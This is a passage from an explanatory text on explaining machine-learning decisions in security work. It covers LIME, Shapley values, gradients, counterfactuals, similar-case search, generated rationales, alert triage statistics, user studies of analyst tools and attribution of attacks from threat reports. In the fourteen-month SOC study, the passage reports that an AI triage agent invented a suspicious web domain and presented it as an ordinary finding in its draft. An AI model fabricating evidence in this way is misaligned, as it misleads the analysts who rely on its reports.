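LIME replaces the model with a simple one that only has to be right near the case in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the input into parts a person can recognise, such as the words of a post. The software then makes thousands of copies with random parts missing, gets the model's score for each copy, and gives more weight to copies that are close to the original. Finally, it fits a linear model, in which each part adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and keeps only a few parts so that the result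 is short enough to read. Formally, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here f is the original model, x is the case to explain, z is an altered copy of x, and z′ lists which parts of x remain in z. The weight π falls as z gets further from x, and Ω penalises complexity.

LIME works for any model that returns a score, and it has exposed bad ones. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which come from the message headers. "Posting" was in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. LIME took under three seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 trees, but ten minutes for an image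 network.

The weights depend heavily on how close a version has to be to the original login to count. If all eight versions count equally, the best linear fit gives weights of 0.39 for F, 0.29 for U and 0.14 for R. If only the closest versions count, the weights approach 0.65, 0.55 and 0.30, which are the drops in score from removing one feature at a time. The first fit gives the login a score of 0.74 instead of 0.90, while the second scores it correctly but gives a harmless login a score of −0.60.

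Neither fit is wrong, but a straight line can't capture how much worse the features are together. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful explanation of this kind if the model isn't roughly linear near the case, and they suggest showing users how closely the fit matches the model. LIME also uses randomly altered copies of the case, so a second run can give a slightly different answer. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking these sources of uncertainty.

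Lundberg and Lee found a set of weights that makes LIME's regression produce Shapley values. For three features, the regression must exactly fit the normal login and the one with all three abnormalities, and it gives the other six versions equal weight. This gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.15 again.

Gradient methods are for neural networks, where software can quickly calculate how much the score would change if an input changed very slightly. The slope at a single point can be misleading, for instance when a score is already near its maximum and barely moves. Integrated gradients therefore add up the slopes along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the case x:

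$$IG_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As with Shapley values, the shares sum to the difference between the two scores. But Sundararajan and Najmi note that the method doesn't work for groups of decision trees, whose scores have no usable slope. It also suits pixels better than the login's features, because the path passes through a user halfway between known and unknown. A heat map from a gradient method shows only which parts of an image affect the network's score. Rudin reproduces two maps of one dog photograph that look nearly the same, although one shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute".

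### Counterfactuals

With a known user, the login would score 0.35, not the 0.60 an analyst might get by subtracting the unknown user's SHAP value of 0.30 from 0.90. The subtraction fails because a Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over many orders of adding the features, and the unknown user (U) contributes most when the other two features are already present.

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have changed the outcome. Without the repeated failures the login scores 0.25, and without the unknown user it scores 0.35, so removing either one clears the alert. Without the rare address it scores 0.60, and the alert still fires. SHAP gives the rare address a share because it raises the score, even though it doesn't affect whether this login sets off an alert. Applying the Shapley formula to the verdict (1 for an alert, 0 for none) instead of the score gives the repeated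 failures and the unknown user half each and the rare address nothing.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turn the idea into a search. If the wanted score is y′, the software looks for an input x′ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term moves the new score toward the target, and the second keeps x′ close to the original x. In practice, the software increases λ until the score is close enough to the target.

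The counterfactual depends on the distance d. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a network that predicts law students' grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam score and race. With ordinary squared distance, one student would have needed to raise a grade average of 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. When they divided each change by how much that feature typically varies, the student instead needed to raise the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9, with the same grades. For Black students, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which showed that the network was using race.

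The measure of typical variation is the median distance from the median, which fails for many security features. If most logins come from known users, the median distance for the feature "known user" is zero, and the software would have to divide by zero. Developers need to set the weight of changes to such features themselves, and should ask analysts which changes are realistic.

Loan applicants use counterfactuals to find out what to change, but analysts can use them to decide which facts to verify, as Wachter and colleagues also propose. If a known username would have cleared the alert, the analyst should first check whether the user is a new employee who isn't in the directory yet. An alert often has several valid counterfactuals, so a tool that shows only one may lead the analyst to check the wrong fact. Counterfactuals also show how to evade the detector, so they shouldn't reach the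 people it is meant to catch.

### A share of a score is not a cause

None of these methods can establish what happened on the network. Suppose an administrator renames an account, and a backup job on a newly rented server keeps trying the old name every night, producing repeated failures, an unknown user and a rare address. The model scores this at 0.90, with shares of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.15, the same as it would for an intruder. The cause is the renaming, which isn't one of the model's features.

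Chen and colleagues explain that marginal Shapley values describe interventions on the numbers going into the model, not on the things those numbers represent. A developer can set R to normal in the model's input and leave F unchanged, but in the real world, blocking the rare address would also stop the failures. Some versions of the Shapley value account for causes, but they require a diagram of what causes what, and for most applications nobody has one.

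A simple model that imitates a complex one can also mislead readers about how the complex one works. Rudin considers a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record alone. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a simple imitation could reproduce most of the model's predictions with a rule about race, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the original uses race.

### Similar past cases

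Software can search the organisation's closed tickets to answer "have we seen this before?" It describes each ticket using the same features as the new alert, measures how far each one is from the alert, and shows the closest ones with their outcomes. If 17 of the 20 closest tickets turned out to be forgotten backup jobs, the analyst has a good first guess about the renamed account, which she could not have got from any set of shares.

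The tickets explain the login's score only if the model computes it by comparing cases. Rudin mentions reasoning from cases as one form an interpretable model can take. If a neural network scores the login and a separate search then finds the tickets, they are evidence about the login but not about the network.

Searching for similar past tickets also repeats old mistakes. If a colleague wrongly closed a similar ticket as benign last year, that ticket now counts in favour of closing this one. Because real attacks are so rare, the nearest tickets to a real attack may all be harmless. A sensible safeguard is to always show the closest confirmed attack next to the closest harmless tickets, with the features in which each differs from the new alert. A new kind of attack has no close precedent, so the display should also make clear when even the nearest ticket differs greatly from the alert.

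### Generated rationales

A language model writes a rationale piece by piece, based on its instructions, the alert and the text it has written so far. This is the most flexible kind of explanation because the model can combine an alert with a threat report, adapt the wording to a junior analyst and answer follow-up questions. But this process doesn't measure how much each feature contributed to a score.

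The problem is clearest when the language model explains another model. Given only the login and the score of 0.90, it might write that the rare address suggests an outsider. That explanation is plausible but misleading, because the address has the smallest share and the alert would have fired without it. A safer design computes the shares and counterfactuals first, has the language model put them into words, and uses an ordinary program to check that the numbers in the text match. The analyst should also be able to see the original numbers.

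When the language model gives the verdict itself, there may be no short list of features to compute shares for. The developer can still remove the stated reason from the input and run the model again. If the verdict stays the same, the stated reason may not have decided it, although another reason could have been enough on its own.

### Which method to use

Developers can work through the choice in this order:

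1. Train a short rule list or a small decision tree on the same data as the complex model. Compare the two on recent cases, counting missed attacks separately from false alarms. If the readable model makes no more of the costly mistakes, use it. This is most likely to work for logins, network connections and account records. For free text, images and video, expect to need a complex model.
2. If people ask "why did this score so high?", use Shapley values for tables of features, grouping duplicate features and showing the baseline next to the shares. Compute them exactly for groups of trees. For text and images, use LIME and show how well it fits, or integrated gradients if the model is a neural network and time is short.
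3. If they ask "what if this had been different?", rerun the model with that change. If they don't know which change to try, search for two or three realistic counterfactuals.
4. If they ask "have we seen this before?", search past cases and leave the model out of it.
5. Use a language model to put any of these answers into words, but not to supply a reason that nobody has computed or looked up.

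## Deciding which security alerts are real

Suppose a detector checks 10,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. It has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of malicious events, and a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day, the results are:

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9.5 | 99.9 | 109.4 |
| No alert | 0.5 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.6 |
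| All events | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Fewer than 9% of the alerts are real. A detector that caught all 10 malicious events would raise this share only to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 49%. Ndichu and colleagues credit the general argument to Axelsson, who described it about two decades ago as the base-rate fallacy.

Analysts therefore spend most of their time on false alerts, and an explanation saves the most time if it helps them discard these quickly. To do that, it has to include something common among false alerts and rare among real ones. Suppose 80% of the false alerts match a scheduled job that the IT department runs, but only 5% of the real ones do. If the explanation shows a matching job, the chance that the alert is real drops from 8.7% to 0.6%. If it shows no match, the chance rises to 31%. A list of the features that raised the score is often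 less useful, because false alerts have high scores too, often for the same reasons.

The 109 alerts would take 18 hours at ten minutes each. If analysts could close the 80 that match a scheduled job in two minutes each, the total would fall to about seven and a half hours. But they would wrongly close a real alert roughly every two days, so somebody should still check a sample of the alerts they close quickly.

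Without help deciding which alerts are real, analysts develop alert fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues say a security operations center has alert fatigue when its false-positive rate, the share of alerts that nobody investigates, or the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift exceeds what it can tolerate. Analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts or relying on the tool's severity score, which creates blind spots that attackers can use. The evidence that accuracy falls comes mostly from analysts' own impressions.

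### Explainers built for security data

General methods such as LIME assume that a straight line can approximate the model near the case being explained and that features are independent. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) argue in *LEMNA* that security data often violate both assumptions. In program code, for example, the meaning of a byte depends on the bytes around it. An image explanation is still useful if it highlights a few wrong pixels, but one wrongly highlighted byte can seriously mislead someone reverse-engineering a program.

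LEMNA fits a mixture of several linear models near the case, which lets it follow a curved boundary between malicious and harmless files. It also limits the weights β that it gives to the features:

$$\sum_j |\beta_j| \le s_1, \qquad \sum_{j\ge 2} |\beta_j-\beta_{j-1}| \le s_2$$

The limit s₁ keeps the explanation short, and s₂ keeps the weights of neighbouring features similar, so LEMNA tends to highlight runs of bytes instead of scattered ones. Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on neural networks that detect malicious PDF files or find where functions start in program code. Its explanations were more faithful than those of existing methods, and they helped the researchers find the causes of some errors and correct them with extra training examples.

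Network traffic violates LEMNA's assumption that neighbouring features should have similar weights. Wei, Li and colleagues point out in *XNIDS* that neighbouring fields in a packet's header can be mutually exclusive. For example, a packet uses TCP or UDP, two ways of carrying data, but not both. If TCP drives an alert, the two should have very different weights, yet LEMNA pulls their weights together. Network detectors also judge each packet in light of earlier ones, so an explanation of only the latest packet might leave out the scan that came before it.

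XNIDS therefore starts by finding the earlier inputs that matter. It runs the detector on a short stretch of recent traffic and doubles the length if the score is off by 0.01 or more. If the score is closer than that, it tries half the length. It then removes hosts and protocols that barely affect the score. Next, it groups related features and fits a linear model g that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\|y-g\|_2^2+(1-\alpha)\lambda\sum_q\sqrt{p_q}\,\|\beta_q\|_2+\alpha\lambda\|\beta\|_1$$

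Here y holds the detector's scores for n altered copies of the traffic, β_q holds the weights of group q, and p_q is the number of features in that group. The sum over groups lets XNIDS drop a whole group, such as everything about UDP, and the last term lets it drop single features. The settings λ and α control how short the explanation is and how much each kind of removal counts.

Wei and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four detectors by neutralising the features each method ranked highest and measuring how quickly detection declined. XNIDS scored between 0.32 and 0.43, where lower is better. LEMNA, which was built for security, was the worst on three of the four detectors, with scores between 0.75 and 0.86. A general method that traces a score back through the network's layers came second on all four. A SOC shouldn't choose an explainer just because it was built for security,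 since it may not suit the SOC's own data. The researchers were testing their own method, XNIDS, and they measured how faithful the explanations were to the detectors, not whether analysts made better decisions.

XNIDS can also turn an explanation into a rule that blocks one connection, one machine or several machines. Operators can exempt critical services or restrict XNIDS to blocking single connections. But if it generated a rule for every alert in the example above, more than 90% of the rules would come from harmless events.

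### From feature names to operational terms

Analysts get little use from a faithful explanation if they can't connect it to their work. Ndichu and colleagues list this among the main barriers to using explanations in a SOC, along with poor integration into existing tools and delays during live investigations. *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) addresses this problem with a framework called EXP-SEC. The framework isolates the packets that probably caused the alert, explains the score using groups of features that may overlap, and translates the result into terms that analysts use. It beat XNIDS on measures that account for groups and overlaps, and performed about as well as XNIDS on ordinary measures.

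Suppose the explainer reports that "syn_count_60s" and "dst_port_22" contributed most to a score. This means that one machine tried to open 340 connections to another machine's remote-login port within a minute. A tool might match this to "brute force", the ATT&CK catalogue's name for guessing passwords. It could then find the same burst in the machine's history every Sunday night for six weeks, and five past tickets in which analysts identified the source as the organisation's own vulnerability scanner.

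Each step adds something the detector did not compute. An analyst can check the number of connections in the log, but "brute force" is an interpretation, and here it is wrong. Tools should show the measurement, the label and the machine's history separately, each with a link to its source. Otherwise, an analyst may accept a technique label that the logs don't support, like the one in the sample explanation from Rastogi and colleagues.

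The history and the tickets are also the most useful for discarding false alerts, because they show what is normal on this network. But they don't prove that an alert is false, because the scanner's history can make an intruder who has taken it over look harmless.

Language models can do some of this translation. Ndichu and colleagues' PAIEL system gives a language model details of the network protocol and the context of an event. Analysts rated its explanations as more accurate and actionable than a baseline model's, although their ratings can't show whether the explanations were faithful. Analysts also query language models directly. In a ten-month study that the survey summarises, 45 SOC analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. The largest category, 31% of the queries, was about understanding, analysing or writing commands.

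### ContextBuddy

In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested whether people decide better when software chooses which information they see. ContextBuddy learns from past investigations which types of information, such as packet counts or payload details, to show for each alert. They had no suitable records from real analysts, so they trained software agents to investigate alerts from two public datasets and had ContextBuddy imitate those agents.

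The researchers then recruited 13 people. None were SOC analysts, and only one had used an intrusion detection system before. Each person classified 12 alerts: four with all the information, four with only ContextBuddy's selection, and four with the option to switch between the two. The display used SHAP to show evidence for and against each type of attack but did not recommend an answer.

| | All information | ContextBuddy's selection | Option to switch |
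|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Seconds per alert | 187 | 142 | 183 |
| Mental load (questionnaire) | 3.53 | 3.36 | 3.88 |
| Trust in explanations (questionnaire) | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |

Participants gave 45 correct answers out of 52 with the selection, compared with 34 when they saw everything. They also beat ContextBuddy working alone, which was right 75% of the time. Seven of the 11 extra correct answers were for harmless events that the detector had wrongly flagged. None of the 13 participants classified these correctly with all the information, but seven did with the selection.

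This is encouraging, because false alarms take up most of an analyst's day. But each participant saw only one false alarm in each condition. Half the alerts were attacks, far more than in a real queue, so the accuracy figures don't apply to a SOC. The differences in mental load and trust were small. Every condition included explanations, so the experiment tested the choice of information and can't show what the explanations contributed.

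The gain disappeared when participants could switch between the full and selected displays. Participants said that the two displays suggested different conclusions on hard alerts, and some followed one while others followed the other. Experienced analysts might handle such conflicts better. The researchers always tested this option last, so tiredness may also have contributed.

### Comparing four forms of explanation

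*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four forms of explanation: a confidence bar, two or three sentences of text, a counterfactual panel, and a hybrid that showed a confidence bar with a written rationale participants could open below it. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each form.

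| | Confidence | Text | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust questionnaire (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The counterfactual and hybrid explanations led to significantly more correct answers than confidence or text alone. The difference between counterfactual and hybrid was about four answers out of 96, which was not significant. Since the hybrid also took less work, it looks like the better choice, at least for tasks like these.

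Nobody in the experiment triaged alerts without an explanation, so it can't show that any form of explanation is better than none. Participants might have got 80% right from the recommendation alone, in which case the confidence bar and the text made them less accurate.

Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation. Measuring calibration would have required comparing each participant's trust with how often the system was right. Rajhans also describes the changed decisions as justified, although the count includes every change, right or wrong.

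The results don't separate the analysts from the students. Separate figures would be useful because Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted the written rationales uncritically. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, and the industry has a commercial interest in finding that well-designed assistants help. Rajhans describes the paper's recommendations as preliminary and asks for larger studies in real SOCs.

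Microsoft ran a larger trial of its Security Copilot with 149 novice analysts. According to Ndichu and colleagues, the trial found that the assistant made them about 26% faster and 7% more accurate. But Microsoft was evaluating its own product, and the trial was unblinded. It also tested the whole assistant, so the gains may have had little to do with explanations.

### Fourteen months in a working SOC

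Participants in Rajhans's experiment took about 20 seconds per alert. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied for fourteen months, tickets took a median of 11.5 minutes from the moment an analyst loaded them into the agent. Six experienced analysts used the agent on 108 live tickets, though three of them handled 100 of those tickets. The analysts chose which tickets to give the agent, so the results may not hold for the whole queue.

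The analysts mostly used the agent's evidence. They kept all of its screenshots in 78 of the 105 tickets that had them, and some in another 17. They tended either to keep a draft nearly unchanged or to rewrite it. In 59 tickets, the final report was at least 95% similar to the draft, while in 28 it was less than 75% similar. Even a report written from scratch was about 50% similar to the draft, because it mentioned the same addresses and machines.

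They relied less on the agent's judgement and filed its verdict on only 72 of the 108 tickets. The agent was uncertain in 40 drafts, and they closed 26 of those tickets as benign, often because they knew what was normal at the university. They also deleted the agent's statement of uncertainty from 26 tickets. They may have had good reasons, but unless they wrote these down, a colleague who reads the ticket later can't tell that there was any doubt.

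The analysts rarely questioned the agent. On 91 tickets they sent no message after starting the investigation. On the rest, they asked for raw evidence six times and for an explanation once. The interface displayed every reasoning step and lookup, but the researchers don't report how often anyone read them. One analyst asked where a suspicious web domain had come from, and it turned out the agent had invented it. The name fitted the pattern in the alert and looked like any other finding in the draft. If the tool had required every finding to link to a lookup, the missing link would have exposed the invention.

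The researchers take the analysts' edits and the mistakes they caught as a sign that they remained vigilant, which is reasonable for the drafts that were uncertain or called an alert malicious. But the published counts imply that the analysts filed all 38 benign drafts as benign. If the agent missed an attack, it was most likely in one of those tickets, and nobody independently rechecked them. Real attacks are so rare that all 38 drafts may well have been right, but for the same reason, the analysts' agreement is weak evidence that they checked.

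The agent probably saved time, but it is hard to say how much because the analysts estimated their manual times from memory, while the measured times included interruptions. One of the three main users closed tickets in a median of 9.9 minutes, compared with an estimated 10 to 20 by hand, and another took 7.6 minutes, compared with about 15. The third took 20.6 minutes, much longer than that analyst's 8-minute estimate for a routine ticket but within the range for a complex one. The researchers estimated the time saved at 30% to 50%.

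Analysts could also rewrite the agent's instructions to change the order of its lookups or the layout of its reports. The median similarity between draft and final report was 98.2% on the 55 tickets that used an analyst's own instructions and 69.8% on the 38 that used the original ones. The analysts who wrote instructions may have been those who liked the agent most, so the difference can't all be attributed to the rewriting. Letting analysts edit the instructions is still an easy way to give each of them evidence in a form they can use.

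### Signs of failure at triage

A SOC can often find signs in its own logs that explanations aren't helping:

- **Analysts never open the explanations.** In Rajhans's experiment, 42% of participants said that they glanced at the confidence display but rarely inspected the details. Sometimes the summary is enough. It is more worrying if analysts also leave explanations closed on alerts where the model is unsure or where they later reverse their decision. Opening a panel doesn't prove that anyone read it, either.
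- **Handling times go up.** Compare the same types of alert before and after the change, and leave out tickets that stayed open overnight. Extra minutes on a real attack may be well spent. Extra minutes on routine false alarms mean that the explanation has become one more thing to read.
- **Every alert comes with the same reason.** A reason that appears on 95% of false alerts and 95% of real ones can't help anyone tell them apart. Check first whether one faulty backup job caused all the alerts, because then the repeated reason is correct and someone should fix the job.
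- **Analysts never overturn a benign verdict.** This is what an excellent system would produce, but also what analysts would produce if they had stopped looking. A second analyst can recheck a random sample without seeing the system's verdict. The sample has to be large, because a few dozen closed tickets will probably contain no attacks at all.

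## Assessing a threat report and attributing an attack

Once analysts know an alert is real, they want to find out what else the intruder did and sometimes who it was. Much of the evidence is in reports by security firms, government agencies and earlier victims, and there are far too many to read. *Beyond Single Reports* (Haque, Hamer et al., 2026) cites an IBM survey in which organisations received an average of 60,000 security blog posts a month.

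In an invented example, an energy company has found an intruder on its network, and a security firm's report describes what looks like the same attack. Employees received an invoice by email. A macro in the invoice started PowerShell, a command tool built into Windows, and used it to download a remote-control program. The firm suspects Group X. Before the company repeats that suspicion, its analyst has to extract the facts from the report, map the behaviour to the ATT&CK catalogue, compare the attack with those of other known groups, and state a judgement. A mistake at any step carries over into the judgement, so she needs an explanation she can check step by step.

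### Extracting the facts

The analyst first wants the indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses, web domains and file hashes (codes that are computed from a file's contents and identify it). The explanation must show the passage each indicator came from.

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested four OpenAI models on the daily work of a large technology company's threat-intelligence team. Between 69% and 88% of the indicators the models extracted were correct. In one case, a model reported the ID of a software change as the hash of a malicious file. The two usually look alike, so a program that checks only the format would have accepted the ID. An analyst who read the surrounding sentence would probably have noticed the mistake.

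A genuine quotation can still mislead. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2) on 350 complete reports averaging about 3,000 words. Earlier studies with better results had mostly used single sentences or short paragraphs. The table gives the range across the three models. Precision is the share of extracted items that were correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the model found. Calibration error, measured only for GPT-4o, is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

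| Extracted item | Precision | Recall | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group behind the attack | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.16 |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.25 |
| Vulnerabilities exploited | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.28 |
| Way in | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 | 0.13 |

Mezzi and colleagues think the models did worse on long reports because these also mention other groups and older attacks. A quoted sentence that names Group Y may describe an attack from three years ago, so the explanation has to include enough of the surrounding text to show which attack the sentence is about.

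The researchers also repeated each request ten times, using settings meant to make the output as repeatable as possible. The average scores hardly changed, with intervals no wider than 0.02. But a model can get the same average each time while making mistakes on different reports, so these intervals don't show how often an analyst who asks twice would get different answers.

### Mapping behaviour to ATT&CK

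ATT&CK divides attackers' behaviour into tactics (what they want to achieve, such as stealing passwords), techniques (how they do it) and more specific sub-techniques. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026) gives an example much like the invoice. A sentence about a macro that starts PowerShell to download a second program contains two techniques, "Command and Scripting Interpreter" and "Ingress Tool Transfer" (bringing in a tool from outside). The annotator has to pick them from a list of 211.

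The explanation should show the relevant words in the report, the part of the ATT&CK definition they satisfy, and the most similar technique the tool rejected. The rejected technique matters because Haque and colleagues found that up to a third of wrong labels came from confusing techniques with similar descriptions. An analyst who can see both definitions can often tell which one fits.

Language models did badly at this step. Ryan and colleagues tested seven open models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,076 sentences from 83 incident reports. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.22. Asking the models to reason step by step made no statistically significant difference. Even after the two human annotators had relabelled the difficult sentences, their agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Some of the models' errors are therefore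 judgement calls, but hardly most of them. The OpenAI models that Chen and colleagues tested did little better. Of the techniques they identified, 18% to 35% were correct, and they found 14% to 23% of the true ones.

Extraction methods identify attack techniques more accurately when their results are pooled across reports on the same campaign. Haque and colleagues tested 29 methods on 90 reports about three major campaigns. Pooling raised F1 by about 26%, and most of the gain came from the first 5 to 15 reports. The best scores were 0.79 for SolarWinds, in which attackers tampered with widely used network software, and 0.55 for XZ Utils, a backdoor in a file-compression tool. This was an easier test than labelling single sentences, because a method only had to find each technique once in the whole set. Pooling also keeps every technique wrongly extracted from any report, so the explanation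 should list the reports behind each technique.

Sub-techniques are even harder to identify than techniques. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) uses records of a computer's activity instead of written reports. With a basic prompt, one security model included the right technique in its first five suggestions 49% of the time, but the right sub-technique only 28% of the time. When the attack had failed, models found the right sub-technique less often, by an average of 11 percentage points, because telling similar sub-techniques apart requires seeing the whole procedure. If the evidence covers only part of the procedure, the tool should name the technique and leave the sub-technique blank.

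An ordinary program can catch some errors. For example, a model in *CyberThreat-Eval* paired one technique's number with another's name, a mismatch that a lookup in the catalogue would have exposed.

### Comparing the attack with known groups

A tool might tell the energy company's analyst that the attack resembles Group X because all its techniques are on X's list. This explanation is less convincing if many other groups use the same techniques. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025), in *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, found that 79 of ATT&CK's 152 groups get victims to open a malicious file. If every group used all its listed techniques in every attack, a malicious file would be only about twice as likely in an attack by Group X as in one by another group picked at random.

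Only 34% of the groups in ATT&CK have a technique linked to no other group, while 73% have a unique program. But when Saha and colleagues added Malpedia, a much larger catalogue, and included exploited vulnerabilities and techniques mentioned in more reports, 64% of the 807 groups still had no unique behaviour.

Some behaviours that appear unique to one group probably aren't. ATT&CK links only APT28 to network denial of service, which means flooding a target with traffic. This kind of attack is common, so other groups probably use it too and the catalogue is incomplete. A tool that labels a technique "used only by Group X" should also show how many reports it has on the other groups.

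Combinations of techniques may identify a group better than single techniques. On average, two groups in ATT&CK share only 7% of the techniques on their combined lists, although Saha and colleagues warn that gaps in the data could explain this. Even a high overlap can be uninformative if the shared techniques are common. TA459 and APT12, for example, have five techniques each and share three, each of which many groups use.

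An explanation of an attribution must include the strongest alternative suspect and the evidence that distinguishes it from the main suspect. Security staff surveyed in *Survey Perspective* (Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2025) listed alternative explanations, confidence scores and links to known attackers among the features they valued most.

### Stating a judgement with the arguments against it

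In an argumentation-based explanation, a conclusion comes with the arguments that support it and those that defeat it. Paredes, Teze and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Domain-specific Explanations in AI-based Cybersecurity Systems*, propose this as one way to explain security decisions. In the energy company's case, the arguments might run like this:

1. The remote-control program contains code that analysts had previously seen only in Group X's attacks, so Group X is responsible.
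2. Somebody leaked that code in March, so anyone could have used it.
3. The program's timestamp shows that its makers built it in January, before the leak.
4. An intruder can set a timestamp to any date.

An argument stands if every argument against it has been defeated. With only the first three arguments, the case against Group X stands, because the timestamp defeats the point about the leak. The fourth argument defeats the timestamp, so the point about the leak stands again and defeats the case. The analyst can now see that the attribution depends on when the program was built. If she finds that someone uploaded a copy to a malware database in February, she can answer the point about the leak without the timestamp. A feature attribution that gave "shared code" the largest share of the score would not have shown her that the build date mattered.

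This works only if someone has thought of the leak and entered it. The rule is also crude. Almost any evidence could be fake, and few arguments would survive if that possibility were enough to defeat them, so developers need some way to weigh arguments. Of the 17 explanation approaches that Paredes and colleagues compared, four use argumentation, and only one of those four expresses uncertainty. None of the 17 accounts for change over time or for contradictions in the data, both of which are common in attributing an attack. Paredes and colleagues had not yet added explanations to the system they based their design on, so their report can't show whether explanations help analysts make better decisions.

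Analysis of competing hypotheses is an older technique from intelligence work, done by hand or with simple software. The analyst lists all the plausible culprits, marks which evidence fits each, and prefers the one with the least evidence against it.

| Evidence | Group X | Group Y | Group Y imitating X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed invoice with a macro | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Code seen before only in X's attacks | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits |
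| Control server that Y used last month | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |

The invoice fits all three hypotheses, so it doesn't help the analyst choose between them, however closely it resembles Group X's past work. Groups X and Y each have one piece of evidence against them, and the imitation hypothesis has none. But imitation fits almost any evidence, so an analyst who only counted the evidence against each hypothesis would choose it nearly every time. The analyst also has to consider how likely Y was to imitate X in the first place.

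The matrix makes the analyst consider rival explanations, while argumentation shows why a piece of evidence should or shouldn't count. A tool could combine them by attaching the arguments about the leak to the cell for the shared code.

There is little evidence that structured analytic techniques, such as analysis of competing hypotheses, improve judgement. *To Know What You Do Not Know* (van Gerwen, Constantino and colleagues, 2024), a chapter from a group of Dutch universities that includes TU Delft, says that researchers have often not studied these techniques well and that the few existing studies have mixed results. That finding is about the techniques as a group, not competing hypotheses in particular. A completed matrix doesn't show that the judgement is right, but it is still a useful record because a colleague can dispute a single cell.

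### When two reports have one source

The Dutch chapter also describes a problem that explaining a single report can't solve. Analysts A and B each send their findings to C, who has to combine them. C can't tell how uncertain the findings are without seeing their sources, which A and B can't share, often because the law or secrecy rules forbid it.

The consequences can be large. Say C thinks there is a 20% chance that Group X is responsible, which is odds of 1 to 4. A's report has a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning that C would be four times as likely to receive it if Group X were responsible as if someone else were. B's report has the same ratio. If the two are independent, C can multiply:

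$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times 4\times 4 = 4$$

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80%. But if A and B both relied on the same informant, B's report adds nothing, and C should multiply by 4 only once:

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times 4 = 1$$

That is a probability of 50%. A third report from the same informant would raise the mistaken figure to 94% and leave the correct one at 50%.

A common grading system can hide the mistake. Under a NATO standard, analysts grade a source by its past reliability and a piece of information by how well it agrees with existing reporting. If B repeats what A's informant said, C may grade B's finding as more credible because it agrees with A's.

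To prevent this, van Gerwen and colleagues suggest recording provenance with PROV, a data model that links each piece of information to the activity that produced it and the person or program responsible. If A and B can't name their informant, they could refer to him by an agreed code, so that C sees that both findings come from the same source. Adding degrees of uncertainty to these records is difficult because PROV treats every statement as either true or false.

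Language models that search the web can run into the same problem. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, GPT-4o processed an average of 6.2 pages per incident, but only 3.5 of them added anything to the original article, according to a second model that compared them. Counting the rest as confirmation would repeat C's mistake.

### Language models on who did it

Finding a group's name in a report is much easier than working out who carried out an attack. In Mezzi and colleagues' test, the models scored 0.87 to 0.89 at finding the name. When given a group's name and description and asked for its country, they were right 70% to 78% of the time. Answers from memory also varied more between repeated runs. In the worst case, Gemini could name a share of a group's exploited vulnerabilities with an interval of 19% to 25%.

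Two models correctly identified the type of group, such as criminal or state-backed, only 2% of the time, far worse than guessing among a few options. This result looks implausibly low. The models and the dataset may have used different labels, since a state-backed group can also be an espionage group.

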